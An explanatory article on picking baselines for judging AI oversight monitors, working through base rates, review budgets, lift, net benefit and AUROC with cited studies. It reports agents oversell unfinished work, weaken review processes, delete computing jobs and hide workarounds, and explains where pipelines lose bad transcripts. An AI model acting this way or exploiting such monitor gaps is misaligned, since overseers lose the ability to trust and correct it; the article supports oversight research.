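# Choosing the Right Baseline for Measuring an AI Oversight Monitor

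## What an oversight monitor does and why its score needs a comparison

An oversight monitor is an automated system that scores or flags another AI system's work for possible error or misbehavior, usually so that a person can check the cases it picks out. Companies use monitors because AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as writing code and running commands) now produce far more work than people can read. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity at the leading AI companies.

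People can read so little of the work that someone has to choose which cases they read, and a monitor is one way to choose. Staff could also pick cases at random (a random audit), select them by a fixed criterion such as length or a keyword (a simple rule), or skim the work themselves and pull out whatever looks odd (human triage). Any of these can serve as a baseline, the method with which the monitor is compared. A developer who reports that a monitor catches 90% of bad behavior has not yet given a reason to prefer it to a baseline. The usefulness of that catch rate depends on how rare the bad behavior is, how much harmless work the monitor also flags, and how many of the flagged cases people read.

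### The monitoring pipeline

The usual arrangement has four stages:

1. An AI agent works on a task, and the system keeps a record of the run. That record is the transcript, and it is the default unit for scoring, flagging and review.
2. A monitor, often another language model, reads the transcript and scores how suspicious it is. Transcripts that score above a chosen threshold get a flag.
3. A filter, where there is one, discards flags that look like common kinds of false alarm.
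4. A person reads what is left, decides whether each transcript is in fact bad, and escalates the serious ones.

The fourth stage usually has the least capacity. The review budget is the number of transcripts people can check, or the hours they can spend checking, in a given period.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a working pipeline of this kind, which the Claude developer ran in April 2026. Two monitors, both built on Claude Opus 4.6, checked the company's internal use of its own agents. One read only completions (the agent's individual responses) and the agent's written reasoning. The other read both prompts and completions, for a sample of the traffic plus everything the first had flagged. Each flagged roughly 1% of the traffic it checked. A second stage then discarded 95% of the second monitor's flags, and a summarizing tool sent a researcher about 30 transcript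 summaries a week. In total, staff read about 50 transcripts a week. The pipeline did not cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or most evaluations. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended this monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

Drawing on Anthropic's later disclosures, Pistillo and colleagues reported that the company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People still review about 50 of those, or one flag in 2,000. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

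The pipeline can lose a bad transcript at any stage. The transcript may come from a setting that the monitor does not cover, score below the threshold, get filtered out, or sit in a queue that nobody finishes. The reviewer may also read it and see nothing wrong. In two incidents that Anthropic described, its model Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. A monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached the reviewer, probably because the second stage concentrated on a set of higher-risk behaviors. Both incidents would count as detected if the detection rate were measured at the monitor, but as missed if it were measured at the reviewer. Anyone who quotes a detection rate should therefore say at which stage it was measured.

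### The running example and the basic terms

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts in one week (a figure unrelated to Anthropic's 100,000 flags). Of these, 100 are bad, meaning that they contain the misbehavior the company is looking for. Staff can fully review 500 transcripts. A real company would not know how many transcripts were bad, and would have to estimate the number from a sample that includes transcripts the monitor did not flag.

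Suppose staff review the 500 transcripts that the monitor scores highest, judge every one correctly, and find that 60 are bad. Those 60 are true positives, or bad transcripts that the monitor flagged. The other 440 are false positives, or harmless transcripts that it flagged.

| Term | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all transcripts that are bad | 100 of 100,000, or 0.1% |
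| Recall | Share of all bad transcripts that the monitor flags | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Precision | Share of flagged transcripts that are bad | 60 of 500, or 12% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags | 440 of 99,900, or 0.44% |

Recall also goes by the names detection rate, true-positive rate and sensitivity.

For the same reviewer time, the simple rule finds 20 bad transcripts and human triage finds 2. The random audit finds 0.5 on average, or one every two weeks, since 500 transcripts are 0.5% of the week's output and should contain 0.5% of the bad ones. Later sections derive or test each of these figures. The monitor finds 120 times as many bad transcripts as the random audit but only three times as many as the simple rule, so its measured advantage depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

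Readers should check the denominator of a false-positive rate before comparing it with another, because papers define the rate differently. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, defines it as the share of a system's flags on clean papers that a panel of judges finds clearly false. A rate defined this way can rise while the number of false alarms falls. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5's false flags on machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from about 9% to 13%. In the running example, the 440 harmless transcripts that the monitor flags are 0.44% of all harmless transcripts but 88% of all flags.

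### The base-rate problem

Now suppose that the company lowers the threshold so that the monitor misses less. At the new setting recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 5%. Both numbers sound respectable, and a developer could fairly print them in a product announcement. For the week in the example they work out as follows:

- True positives: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- False positives: 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995
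- Flags in total: 90 + 4,995 = 5,085
- Precision: 90 ÷ 5,085 = about 1.8%

Staff can still review only 500 transcripts a week. If they pick those 500 at random from the flags, they should expect to find 500 × 1.8%, or about 9 bad transcripts. That is well above the random audit's 0.5, but less than half of what the simple rule finds. To find all 90, staff would have to read all 5,085 flags, which would take about ten weeks for each week of output.

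The monitor is the same one that found 60. In the first case people read the transcripts with the highest scores, and in the second they read flags in no particular order. A team that keeps only a yes-or-no flag and throws the score away puts itself in the second position, however good the scores were. (How to measure a monitor's ranking, as distinct from its flags, is a matter for the section on fixed review budgets.)

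The cause of the flood of false alarms is arithmetic. Harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so a small share of the harmless ones is still a crowd. In general:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

A shorter way to get the same result is to divide recall by the false-positive rate. Here, 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so a flag multiplies the odds that a transcript is bad by 18. Those odds start at 1 to 999, so a flag raises them only to 18 to 999, and about 2% of flags are right. If bad transcripts were as common as harmless ones, the odds would start at 1 to 1, a flag would raise them to 18 to 1, and about 95% of flags would be right.

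Tests of monitors and auditors often use mixtures close to that second case, because a test with very few bad cases takes a lot of work and yields little information. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave AI-assisted human auditors the full records of research projects and asked them to tell which ones a researcher had deliberately sabotaged. Of the 104 audits, 55 were of sabotaged projects. When an audit counted as a flag if the auditor put the chance of sabotage at 54% or more, the auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged cases and 31% of the honest ones, so about two flags in three were correct. Shenoy and colleagues calculated that at a prevalence of 1%, and at a nearly identical threshold, only about 1.6% of flags would involve sabotage, which is little better than the 1% expected from choosing projects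 at random.

That calculation assumes that the measured rates would stay the same where sabotage is rare, but they might not. The auditors knew that each project had an even chance of being sabotaged. People who expect sabotage in one case out of a hundred would probably flag fewer projects, but they would probably also catch less sabotage, so the corrected result could be higher or lower.

### How rare misbehavior is in practice

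The base rate matters so much that a company would like to look it up. Published figures exist, but they cover an enormous range.

At the high end, Zhang (2026) studied about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organization Transluce in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. A language-model judge looked for two behaviors: overselling success, as when an agent declares unfinished work complete, and monitor evasion, as when an agent weakens a review process without the user's permission. Cases counted as severe if they were flagrant or had significant consequences. In sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, the judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788. The headline figure of "around 2%" comes only from this dataset. In the remaining sessions, which came from Transluce's own coding traffic, the rates were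 0.0% and 0.1%. Even with the same judge and definitions, prevalence in one organization's traffic was a poor guide to prevalence in another's.

At the low end, Anthropic reported that in less than 0.0002% of completions, or under two in a million, Claude Mythos Preview got around an obstacle in a way it should not have and then was dishonest about the workaround or made it harder to notice.

The two figures differ by a factor of about 10,000, but they use different units. Zhang's is a share of sessions and Anthropic's is a share of completions, and one session can contain many completions. If a typical session had 100 completions and a bad session had one bad completion, 2% of sessions would be 0.02% of completions. The difference in units alone would then account for a factor of 100 in the gap. The two figures also cover different behaviors, agents and users.

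Anthropic's figure is also limited to what its own pipeline counted, so it excludes concealment that the monitors missed or the filter discarded. The true rate could be higher, and using the figure to estimate how much the same pipeline catches would be circular. Zhang's judge can also err. Zhang designed its rubrics particularly to avoid false positives among severe cases, which may have made the judge miss some real ones.

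The next table applies this range of prevalences to the looser threshold in the running example, holding recall at 90% and the false-positive rate at 5%. It treats every prevalence as a share of transcripts, which is a simplification for Anthropic's figure. The top row represents a test with equal numbers of bad and harmless cases.

| Prevalence | Bad transcripts in 100,000 | Flags | Precision | Bad transcripts found in 500 blind reviews of flags |
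|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 47,500 | 95% | 474 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 6,700 | 27% | 134 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 5,085 | 1.8% | 9 |
| 0.0002% | 0.2 | about 5,000 | 0.004% | 0.02 |

In the second row, the monitor is clearly useful without further refinement because more than a quarter of what people read is bad. In the last row, they would read for about a year before finding one bad case. A company that takes its recall and false-positive rate from a balanced test without adjusting for prevalence will plan for the results in the first row, but its actual results may be closer to those in the last row.

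A monitor's false-positive rate, like prevalence, depends on the unit used to count it. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on individual calls in an agent's run. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, 59% of episodes had at least one flag. (The share would have been about 69% if the flags had been independent, but they clustered in the same episodes.) If the monitor in the running example had a 5% false-positive rate per call, and its flags spread over transcripts in the same way, staff with time for 500 reviews would face about 59,000 flagged transcripts a week instead of 5,085.

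## Matching the comparison to the decision

The monitor's 60 catches a week look excellent next to the random audit's 0.5 but more modest next to the simple rule's 20. The two comparisons are relevant to different decisions, so a company should know which decision it is making before it picks a baseline.

| Decision | Baseline | Reason | Bad transcripts found per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the monitor rank transcripts better than chance? | Random audit | A random audit finds bad transcripts in proportion to their prevalence, so anything beyond that comes from the monitor's ranking | 60 against 0.5 |
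| Does the job need a language model? | Simple rule | A rule costs almost nothing to run, so only the extra catches can pay for the model | 60 against 20 |
| Can the monitor replace staff who skim transcripts, or free them for other work? | Human triage | The company would give up whatever those staff now find | 60 against 2 |
| Should the company upgrade to a new monitor? | The monitor now in use | The company already has the old monitor's catches, so only the difference is a gain | The new monitor's catches against 60 |
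| Is review worth the staff time at all? | Reviewing nothing | Reviewers could be doing other work | 60 against 0 |
| Should people read everything? | Reviewing everything | Full review finds what any selection leaves behind, at a much higher cost | 60 against 100 |

The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) matches control groups to the objectives of drug trials in the same way. A trial against a placebo can measure only the absolute size of a drug's effect, and a trial that aims to beat an existing drug can only rank the two. A trial with both controls can do both. A company that faces several of the decisions in the table can likewise run several baselines on the same week of transcripts.

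A company that wants to replace staff with a monitor may only need to show that the monitor finds about as many bad transcripts as the staff do. However, the FDA guidance also points out that two treatments look similar when neither works. In the running example, human triage finds an average of two bad transcripts a week. If catches vary by chance, staff will find one or none in about 41% of weeks, while a worthless monitor that picks transcripts at random will find at least one in about 39% of weeks. A one-week test could easily make the worthless monitor look as good as the staff. A longer test with a random audit alongside would show whether either method beats chance.

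When a new monitor is compared with the one it would replace, the choice of test cases can decide the result. The FDA warns that a trial favors the new drug if many of its patients have already failed to respond to the old one. Similarly, a test set built from incidents the current monitor missed would favor its replacement, while one built from incidents discovered because the current monitor flagged them would favor the current monitor.

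The extra benefit of a language model can be small once a cheaper method is in place. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) compared a deterministic pipeline with a version that sent 31% of 12,439 cases to a language-model reviewer. The reviewer roughly doubled the mean cost and raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.0041. The team could not have learned how little the language model added by comparing it with chance. However, this was a single run, and ransomware may suit deterministic methods better than agent misbehavior does.

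A company looking for misbehavior that nobody has specified in advance cannot use a keyword rule as a baseline, because nobody can write a rule for behavior they have not thought of. Uniform random sampling is a natural baseline in this case. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool for finding such misbehavior. The tool summarizes agents' actions and points reviewers to behavior that is unusually common in one group of agents compared with others. Across three test settings, reviewers using the tool reached a confirmed problem within the first four actions, with 6 to 23 times less effort than under uniform sampling.

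### What the review is for

Companies review transcripts to find bad ones, to estimate how common they are, and to deter misbehavior. A method that does one of these jobs well can do another badly.

In the example, reading the 500 highest-scoring transcripts is the best way to find bad ones but a terrible way to estimate prevalence. Applying the monitor's 12% precision to the whole week would give an estimate of 12,000 bad transcripts, when the agents produced only 100. The random audit's estimate is right on average over many weeks, but the audit finds no bad transcripts in about 61% of them. Deterrence requires selection that an agent or its user cannot predict, so a known rule about length or keywords does not work for this purpose.

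Tax authorities face the same conflict. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, stratified by type of taxpayer, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It separately audits returns that look risky to collect the money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used IRS data from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. Greedy selection, which picks the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, did well at finding money but produced substantially biased estimates. Adding even a small share of random picks greatly reduced the bias but was not guaranteed to remove it.

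Henderson and colleagues also proposed a compromise. Their method groups returns by predicted risk and samples more heavily from the riskier groups, with a known probability of selecting each return. Weighting each result by the inverse of that probability makes the estimate unbiased. The method found about as much money as the alternatives, but its estimates varied more. This could be a serious problem where bad cases are rare. In the running example, a single bad transcript with a 0.5% chance of selection would add 200 to the estimated total.

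A simpler approach is to reserve part of the budget for random selection. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends this for audits of whether people still understand the research that AI systems produce. Auditors could pick most cases for importance, novelty or signs that no human had reviewed them, and draw the rest at random to track trends. If 25% of audits would reveal a failure, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one. At the running example's prevalence of 0.1%, a 99% chance would require about 4,600 random reviews.

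### Net benefit

A method can find more bad transcripts than its rivals and still waste staff time, if a catch is worth too little. Medical researchers have a standard way to bring that value into the comparison. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, started from the threshold probability, the risk of disease at which a patient would just choose treatment. The choice of threshold reveals how the patient weighs a missed disease against unnecessary treatment. With *p* as the threshold and *N* as the number of patients, the formula is:

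net benefit = (true positives ÷ *N*) − (false positives ÷ *N*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

A doctor who would biopsy at most 10 men to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%. This doctor gives nine unnecessary biopsies the same weight as one cancer found, so net benefit subtracts one ninth of a true positive for each false positive. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) applies this to an imaginary group of 100 men, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. A new marker is positive for 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25 with cancer. Following the marker gives a net benefit of 22% − 50% × 1/9 = 16.4%, while biopsying everyone gives 25% − 75% × 1/9 = 16.7%. At this threshold the doctor should ignore the marker and biopsy everyone, even though the marker's recall is 88%. At a threshold of 20%, following the marker is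 better, with a net benefit of 9.5% compared with 6.3% for biopsying everyone.

Decision curve analysis always includes two default strategies, treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that both are often reasonable choices for a doctor. For AI oversight, the equivalents are reviewing everything and reviewing nothing, and companies already leave nearly all of their agents' work unreviewed.

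A simplified version for the running example charges one unit for every review, whether or not it finds anything:

net weekly value = value of a catch × bad transcripts found − number of reviews

The value of a catch is the largest number of transcripts the company would read to find a single bad one. The table gives the net weekly value, in reviews, for several possible values of a catch.

| Method | Catch worth 10 reviews | Worth 100 | Worth 1,000 | Worth 3,000 |
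|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 100 | 5,500 | 59,500 | 179,500 |
| Simple rule | −300 | 1,500 | 19,500 | 59,500 |
| Human triage | −480 | −300 | 1,500 | 5,500 |
| Random audit | −495 | −450 | 0 | 1,000 |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full review | −99,000 | −90,000 | 0 | 200,000 |

The simplified formula agrees with the medical one. Vickers and Elkin's formula subtracts only the 440 reviews that find nothing, but at a threshold of 1% it counts each catch as worth 99 of those reviews. That gives 60 × 99 − 440, which is also 5,500. Dividing by 99 and then by the 100,000 transcripts converts the result to their units.

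The random audit and full review both break even when catching a bad transcript is worth 1,000 reviews, because under both methods one in 1,000 of the transcripts reviewed is bad.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that reviewing selected cases beats reviewing none if the share of bad cases among those selected is above the threshold, and beats reviewing all if the share among those left out is below it. When a catch is worth 100 reviews, the threshold is 1%. The monitor, with 12% precision, and the rule, with 4%, therefore beat reviewing none, while human triage at 0.4% and the random audit at 0.1% do not.

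The monitor leaves 40 bad transcripts among the 99,500 that nobody reads, or about 0.04%. Full review would therefore be better than the monitor only if catching one bad transcript were worth more than about 2,490 reviews. If a catch were worth that much, a company would have a strong argument for hiring more reviewers, whichever monitor it used. The current staff could not do a full review anyway, because they would need 200 weeks to read one week of output.

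Hoessly also showed that when two methods select the same number of cases, the one with the higher precision always has the higher net benefit. The value of a catch therefore cannot change the ranking of the four methods that use 500 reviews. It only determines which of them are better than no review. The value is a judgment, and Vickers and colleagues recommend trying a range of reasonable values instead of looking for the correct one.

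This form of net benefit counts catches as the only benefit. The random audit scores −450 even with its occasional catches included. In return for that loss, the company gets an estimate of prevalence and whatever deterrence the audit provides. If the company needs the estimate, the negative score is no reason to stop the audit.

### Giving every method the same resources

The figures above count reviewers' time but not the cost of running the monitor. Suppose that cost equals 100 reviews a week. At $50 of staff time per review, that would be $5,000, or five cents for each of the 100,000 transcripts. The monitor and its reviewers would then cost as much as 600 reviews, so each baseline should also get 600 reviews.

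With 600 reviews, the random audit finds 0.6 bad transcripts on average. The simple rule finds 24 if bad transcripts are as common in the next 100 on its list as in the first 500, which is a generous assumption. The monitor then finds 2.5 times as many as the rule, down from 3 times. On the same assumption, the rule would need 1,500 reviews to find 60 bad transcripts, so a monitor that cost as much to run as 1,000 reviews a week would have no lead over the rule.

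The net value should also account for the cost of running the monitor. Vickers and colleagues make a similar adjustment for medical tests by asking how many times a doctor would be willing to run a perfect test to find one case. If the answer is 30 scans, they subtract one thirtieth of the value of finding a cancer from the net benefit for each scan. In the running example, subtracting the monitor's cost lowers its net weekly value from 5,500 to 5,400 when a catch is worth 100 reviews.

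Comparing two monitors at equal resources can reverse their ranking. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compared two ways of using a language model to audit agents. In one, the model read every action, and in the other, it read only the actions a gate selected. The full audit caught 81.5% of 81 unsafe runs and the tuned gate caught 72.8%, but the gate used 69% fewer tokens (the units of text that language model providers charge for). With the gate's token budget, a full audit could cover only about 31% of runs. Auditing a random 31% would catch about 25% of the unsafe runs.

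The full audit could still be the better choice for a company with plenty of computing power. But it raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs, compared with 5.9% for the gate, so it would also use more reviewer time. The comparison has to account for whichever resource is scarce, whether that is computing power or reviewer time.

*What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), a study of software optimization rather than oversight, shows why researchers should check the budgets behind a winning method. It limited a method that pools several language-model sessions to about 26 labeled examples per trial, while rival methods had up to 24. With these nearly equal budgets, a method with no language model substantially outperformed the pooled method across 49 datasets. Another language-model method did better than both, so the result is not a general argument against using language models.

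The FDA raises a related concern that an established drug can look weak merely because the trial used too low a dose. Similarly, it would be unfair to compare a monitor that gets 500 reviews with a random audit of 50 transcripts, or with human triage by staff who had only an hour a week for it.

### Delay and set-up costs

A monitor's flag may lose much of its value if it comes too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gave monitors credit only when their first flag fell between an agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the harm. In one of its examples, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email and at message 68 emails the stolen data to the attacker, so a first flag at message 71 earns no credit.

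These windows can be very short, with a median of 10 messages when a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and 2 when an attacker had hidden an instruction in a tool's output. On the split requests, all 17 monitor configurations were poor at flagging within the window, although the best were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones when timing did not count.

If a company is deciding whether to let a monitor block actions, it should compare the monitor with something else that can act in time, such as a simple rule running live. A weekly random audit cannot stop a run that has already finished, but it can still find damage that staff can repair or a fault to fix before the next run. The company should therefore value late catches separately. Suppose that 50 of the monitor's 60 catches come too late and are worth 20 reviews each instead of 100. Before running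 costs, the monitor's net weekly value falls from 5,500 reviews to 1,500, the same as that of a simple rule whose 20 catches all come in time.

A monitor can also delay harmless work. In the ransomware study, the slowest 5% of decisions took at least 218 milliseconds without the language model and almost 23 seconds with it. A team that reads transcripts once a week would hardly notice the difference, but a system that holds each action until the monitor approves it could become unusable.

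The resources needed for set-up matter most when a monitor will be used only briefly. When the monitor and the rule each get resources equal to 600 reviews, the monitor finds 36 more bad transcripts a week. If catching one is worth 100 reviews, the weekly gain is worth 3,600 reviews. If building and testing the monitor took resources equal to 18,000 more reviews than writing the rule, the company would recover the difference in five weeks. It would have to recover much of that again whenever a change in its agents forced it to rebuild the monitor.

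### Likelihood of error and value of review

The calculations so far mostly treat all catches as equally useful. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested what happens when some errors are much easier to correct than others. They used wrong answers from AI assistants to compare a queue that ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong with one that ranks them by how much good a review would do. The second queue multiplies the likelihood of error by the ease of correction and the severity, then divides by the cost of review.

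The test set had 720 answers based on public financial and scientific data. Half were correct, and half contained errors that the researchers had introduced, such as a changed number or a claim that went beyond its evidence. The budget was 144 reviews, or 20% of the answers. An error counted as repaired if it was in the queue and a fixed rule could correct it from the available evidence. The figures below are approximate averages over 32 repetitions.

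| Queue | Wrong answers reviewed | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 72 | 32 |
| Ranked by likelihood of error | 142 | 43 |
| Ranked by value of review | 144 | 102 |

Ranking by likelihood found about twice as many errors as random review but led to only a third more repairs. It filled much of the queue with answers that were very likely wrong but that the rules could not correct. A team that reported only the number of errors found would have seen almost no difference between the two rankings.

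The size of the gain depends heavily on how Park and colleagues built the test. They set the ease-of-correction scores by hand for each type of error, and the type of error also largely determined whether the repair rules could succeed. When they raised the two components of those scores by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. Every review had the same cost in the main test, and no human reviewers took part. The advantage in repairs held at lower error rates, but the lowest they tried was 5%, 50 times the prevalence in the running example.

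However, ranking by value of review left 67% of the errors unreviewed when weighted by severity, compared with 55% for ranking by likelihood. In one set of results, it left every claim that overstated its evidence unreviewed. Ranking agent misbehavior this way would be dangerous, because deliberate sabotage may be both severe and hard to fix.

The distinction is still useful when a company compares methods. If staff could do something about 18 of the simple rule's 20 catches but only 15 of the monitor's 60, the rule would be better at preventing harm, even though it found only a third as many bad transcripts.

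## Measuring detection at a fixed review budget

A company has to count catches the same way for every method it compares. The simplest way is to use each method to pick the same number of transcripts for people to review, then count how many of those turn out to be bad.

### Precision, recall and lift at budget

Three measures express that count:

- precision at budget = bad transcripts found ÷ transcripts reviewed
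- recall at budget = bad transcripts found ÷ all bad transcripts
- lift = recall at budget ÷ share of all transcripts reviewed

The last formula divides a method's recall by what a random audit of the same size would achieve on average. A lift of 1 means that the method chooses no better than chance. For the running example, with 500 reviews of 100,000 transcripts:

| Method | Bad transcripts found | Precision at budget | Recall at budget | Lift |
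|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 60 | 12% | 60% | 120 |
| Simple rule | 20 | 4% | 20% | 40 |
| Random audit (average) | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1 |
| Perfect ranking | 100 | 20% | 100% | 200 |

Recall at budget can be far lower than the recall of the monitor's flags. Under the looser threshold described earlier, the flags have a recall of 90%, but recall at budget is about 9% if staff read them in no particular order.

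For one week and one budget, the three measures always rank methods in the same order, because each is the number of catches divided by a constant. Reporting all three therefore adds no evidence about which method is better. Precision is the easiest to obtain, because staff know it as soon as they finish the week's reviews. Recall and lift also require the total number of bad transcripts, which a real company has to estimate.

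The maximum possible lift depends on the review budget and the prevalence of bad transcripts. Lift equals recall (the share of bad transcripts found) ÷ budget share, and it also equals precision ÷ prevalence. Neither recall nor precision can exceed 100%, so lift cannot exceed 1 ÷ budget share or 1 ÷ prevalence, whichever is lower. In the example, these limits are 200 and 1,000, so a perfect ranking has a lift of 200.

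If 2% of the week's transcripts were bad instead, which is about the rate of severe cases that Zhang found for each behavior in the SWE-chat sessions, there would be 2,000 bad transcripts. A perfect ranking would fill all 500 reviews with them. Its precision would be 100%, but its recall would be only 25%, and its lift would be only 50, less than half that of the error-prone monitor in the example.

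The same monitor's lift can also vary widely with the share of transcripts that are bad and the number that staff review. If the example monitor kept its 60% recall and 0.44% false-positive rate where 2% of transcripts were bad, it would flag 1,200 bad and about 430 harmless transcripts, and its lift over a random audit of the same size would be about 37. Within the original week, its lift falls from 120 at 500 reviews to about 18 if staff read all 5,085 flags under the looser threshold. If staff reviewed every transcript, every method would have a lift of 1.

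A vendor's claim that its monitor is "100 times better than random" means little without the prevalence and the review budget. It also cannot show that the monitor is better than a rival that was 40 times better than random on other transcripts. Two methods are comparable when they choose the same number of transcripts from the same pool.

### Residual risk

A company may care less about what reviewers found than about what they left behind. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, studied how well language models' judgments of their own answers can direct a limited amount of review. One of their two main mathematical results concerns residual risk, the share of bad cases among those that nobody reviewed:

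residual risk = prevalence × (1 − recall at budget) ÷ (1 − budget share)

For the example's monitor, this gives 0.1% × 0.4 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.04%, the same as dividing the 40 unread bad transcripts by all 99,500 unread transcripts.

Once the prevalence and budget are known, recall determines residual risk exactly. Gulati and Wunder point out that high recall and low residual risk from the same test are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

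Residual risk can also make a useless method sound good when misbehavior is rare. The share of unread transcripts that are harmless is 99.96% with the monitor, 99.92% with the simple rule, and 99.90% with a random audit, the same as with no review. A company could truthfully advertise that more than 99.9% of the work its staff never read was free of misbehavior, even if its monitor were barely better than random selection. Residual risk is informative only when compared with the residual risk that a baseline would leave.

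### What AUROC measures

Papers about monitors often report AUROC, a measure that does not depend on the review budget. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A monitor that ranks at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every bad case above every harmless one has an AUROC of 1. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest.

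AUROC does not change with prevalence if the scores of bad and harmless cases keep the same distributions, so researchers can estimate it from a balanced test set. Another advantage is that it uses every score rather than depending on a single threshold. But a company that can review only 500 cases uses only the top of the ranking, and AUROC gives that part almost no weight.

The second result from Gulati and Wunder shows why:

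average recall over all budgets from 0 to 100% = prevalence ÷ 2 + (1 − prevalence) × AUROC

The formula follows from considering one bad transcript as the budget grows. Staff find it at every budget large enough to reach its place in the ranking, so the share of budgets at which they find it equals the share of transcripts ranked below it. The probability that a harmless transcript ranks below a bad one is the AUROC, and another bad transcript ranks below it half the time on average. Weighting these two probabilities by the shares of harmless and bad transcripts gives the formula.

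At the example's prevalence of 0.1%, recall averaged over all review budgets is almost identical to AUROC. This average gives a budget of 500 transcripts the same weight as a budget of 80,000. Budgets from 0 to 500 make up 0.5% of the range, so the difference between perfect and zero recall at those budgets can change AUROC by only about 0.005, which would be lost to rounding in many papers.

Two hypothetical monitors rank the transcripts from the example's week. Monitor A puts 60 of the 100 bad transcripts in the top 500 and spreads the other 40 evenly through the rest, as a random ranking would. Monitor B puts none in the top 500 but spreads all 100 evenly over the next 10,000 places.

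| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Bad transcripts found in 500 reviews | 60 | 0 |
| Found in 5,500 reviews | 62 | 50 |
| Found in 10,500 reviews | 64 | 100 |

Anyone choosing by AUROC would pick monitor B, and the staff would find no bad transcripts. They would need to read about 6,750 transcripts a week, more than 13 times their capacity, before B caught as many bad transcripts as A. B could still be useful as a first filter for a second, more careful monitor, because it rules out almost 90% of the traffic without discarding any bad transcripts.

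### An experiment at 5% review

The invented monitors are extreme, but Gulati and Wunder found a milder version of the same pattern in real models. They tested three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K (grade-school math word problems) and MATH (competition math problems). Each model solved the problems and then judged whether its own answers were correct.

The experiment compared two ways of ranking the answers for review. The first, labeled "judge" in the table, used the probability that the model assigned to YES rather than NO when it judged the answer. The second used a probe trained on the model's internal activity at the moment of that judgment. Each method could select 5% of the answers, and a catch was a wrong answer among those selected. The last column gives the recall of a perfect ranking, calculated from the number of wrong answers.

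| Model and dataset | Wrong answers | AUROC: judge | AUROC: probe | Recall at 5%: judge | Recall at 5%: probe | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 30.8% | 40.2% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12.0% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
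| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 15.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

The probe found more wrong answers than the judge in all six settings. Its gain in recall ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5, the judge had a slightly higher AUROC, though the difference could be due to chance. When 5% of answers were reviewed, the probe still found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

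The gains are hard to compare with each other because of the ceilings in the last column. Where the probe gained 1.3 points, the judge was already within three points of a perfect ranking, so the probe closed nearly half of the remaining gap, compared with about 40% where it gained 22.5 points. With Llama 3.1 on MATH, the probe's AUROC was only 0.865, but essentially every answer it selected was wrong, so no method could have done noticeably better with that budget.

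How much a gain in recall reduces residual risk also depends on how common wrong answers are. The 22.5-point gain for Gemma 3 on GSM8K lowered the error rate among unreviewed answers by 1.44 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 on the same dataset, a gain of only 10.7 points lowered it by 2.01 percentage points, because wrong answers were almost three times as common.

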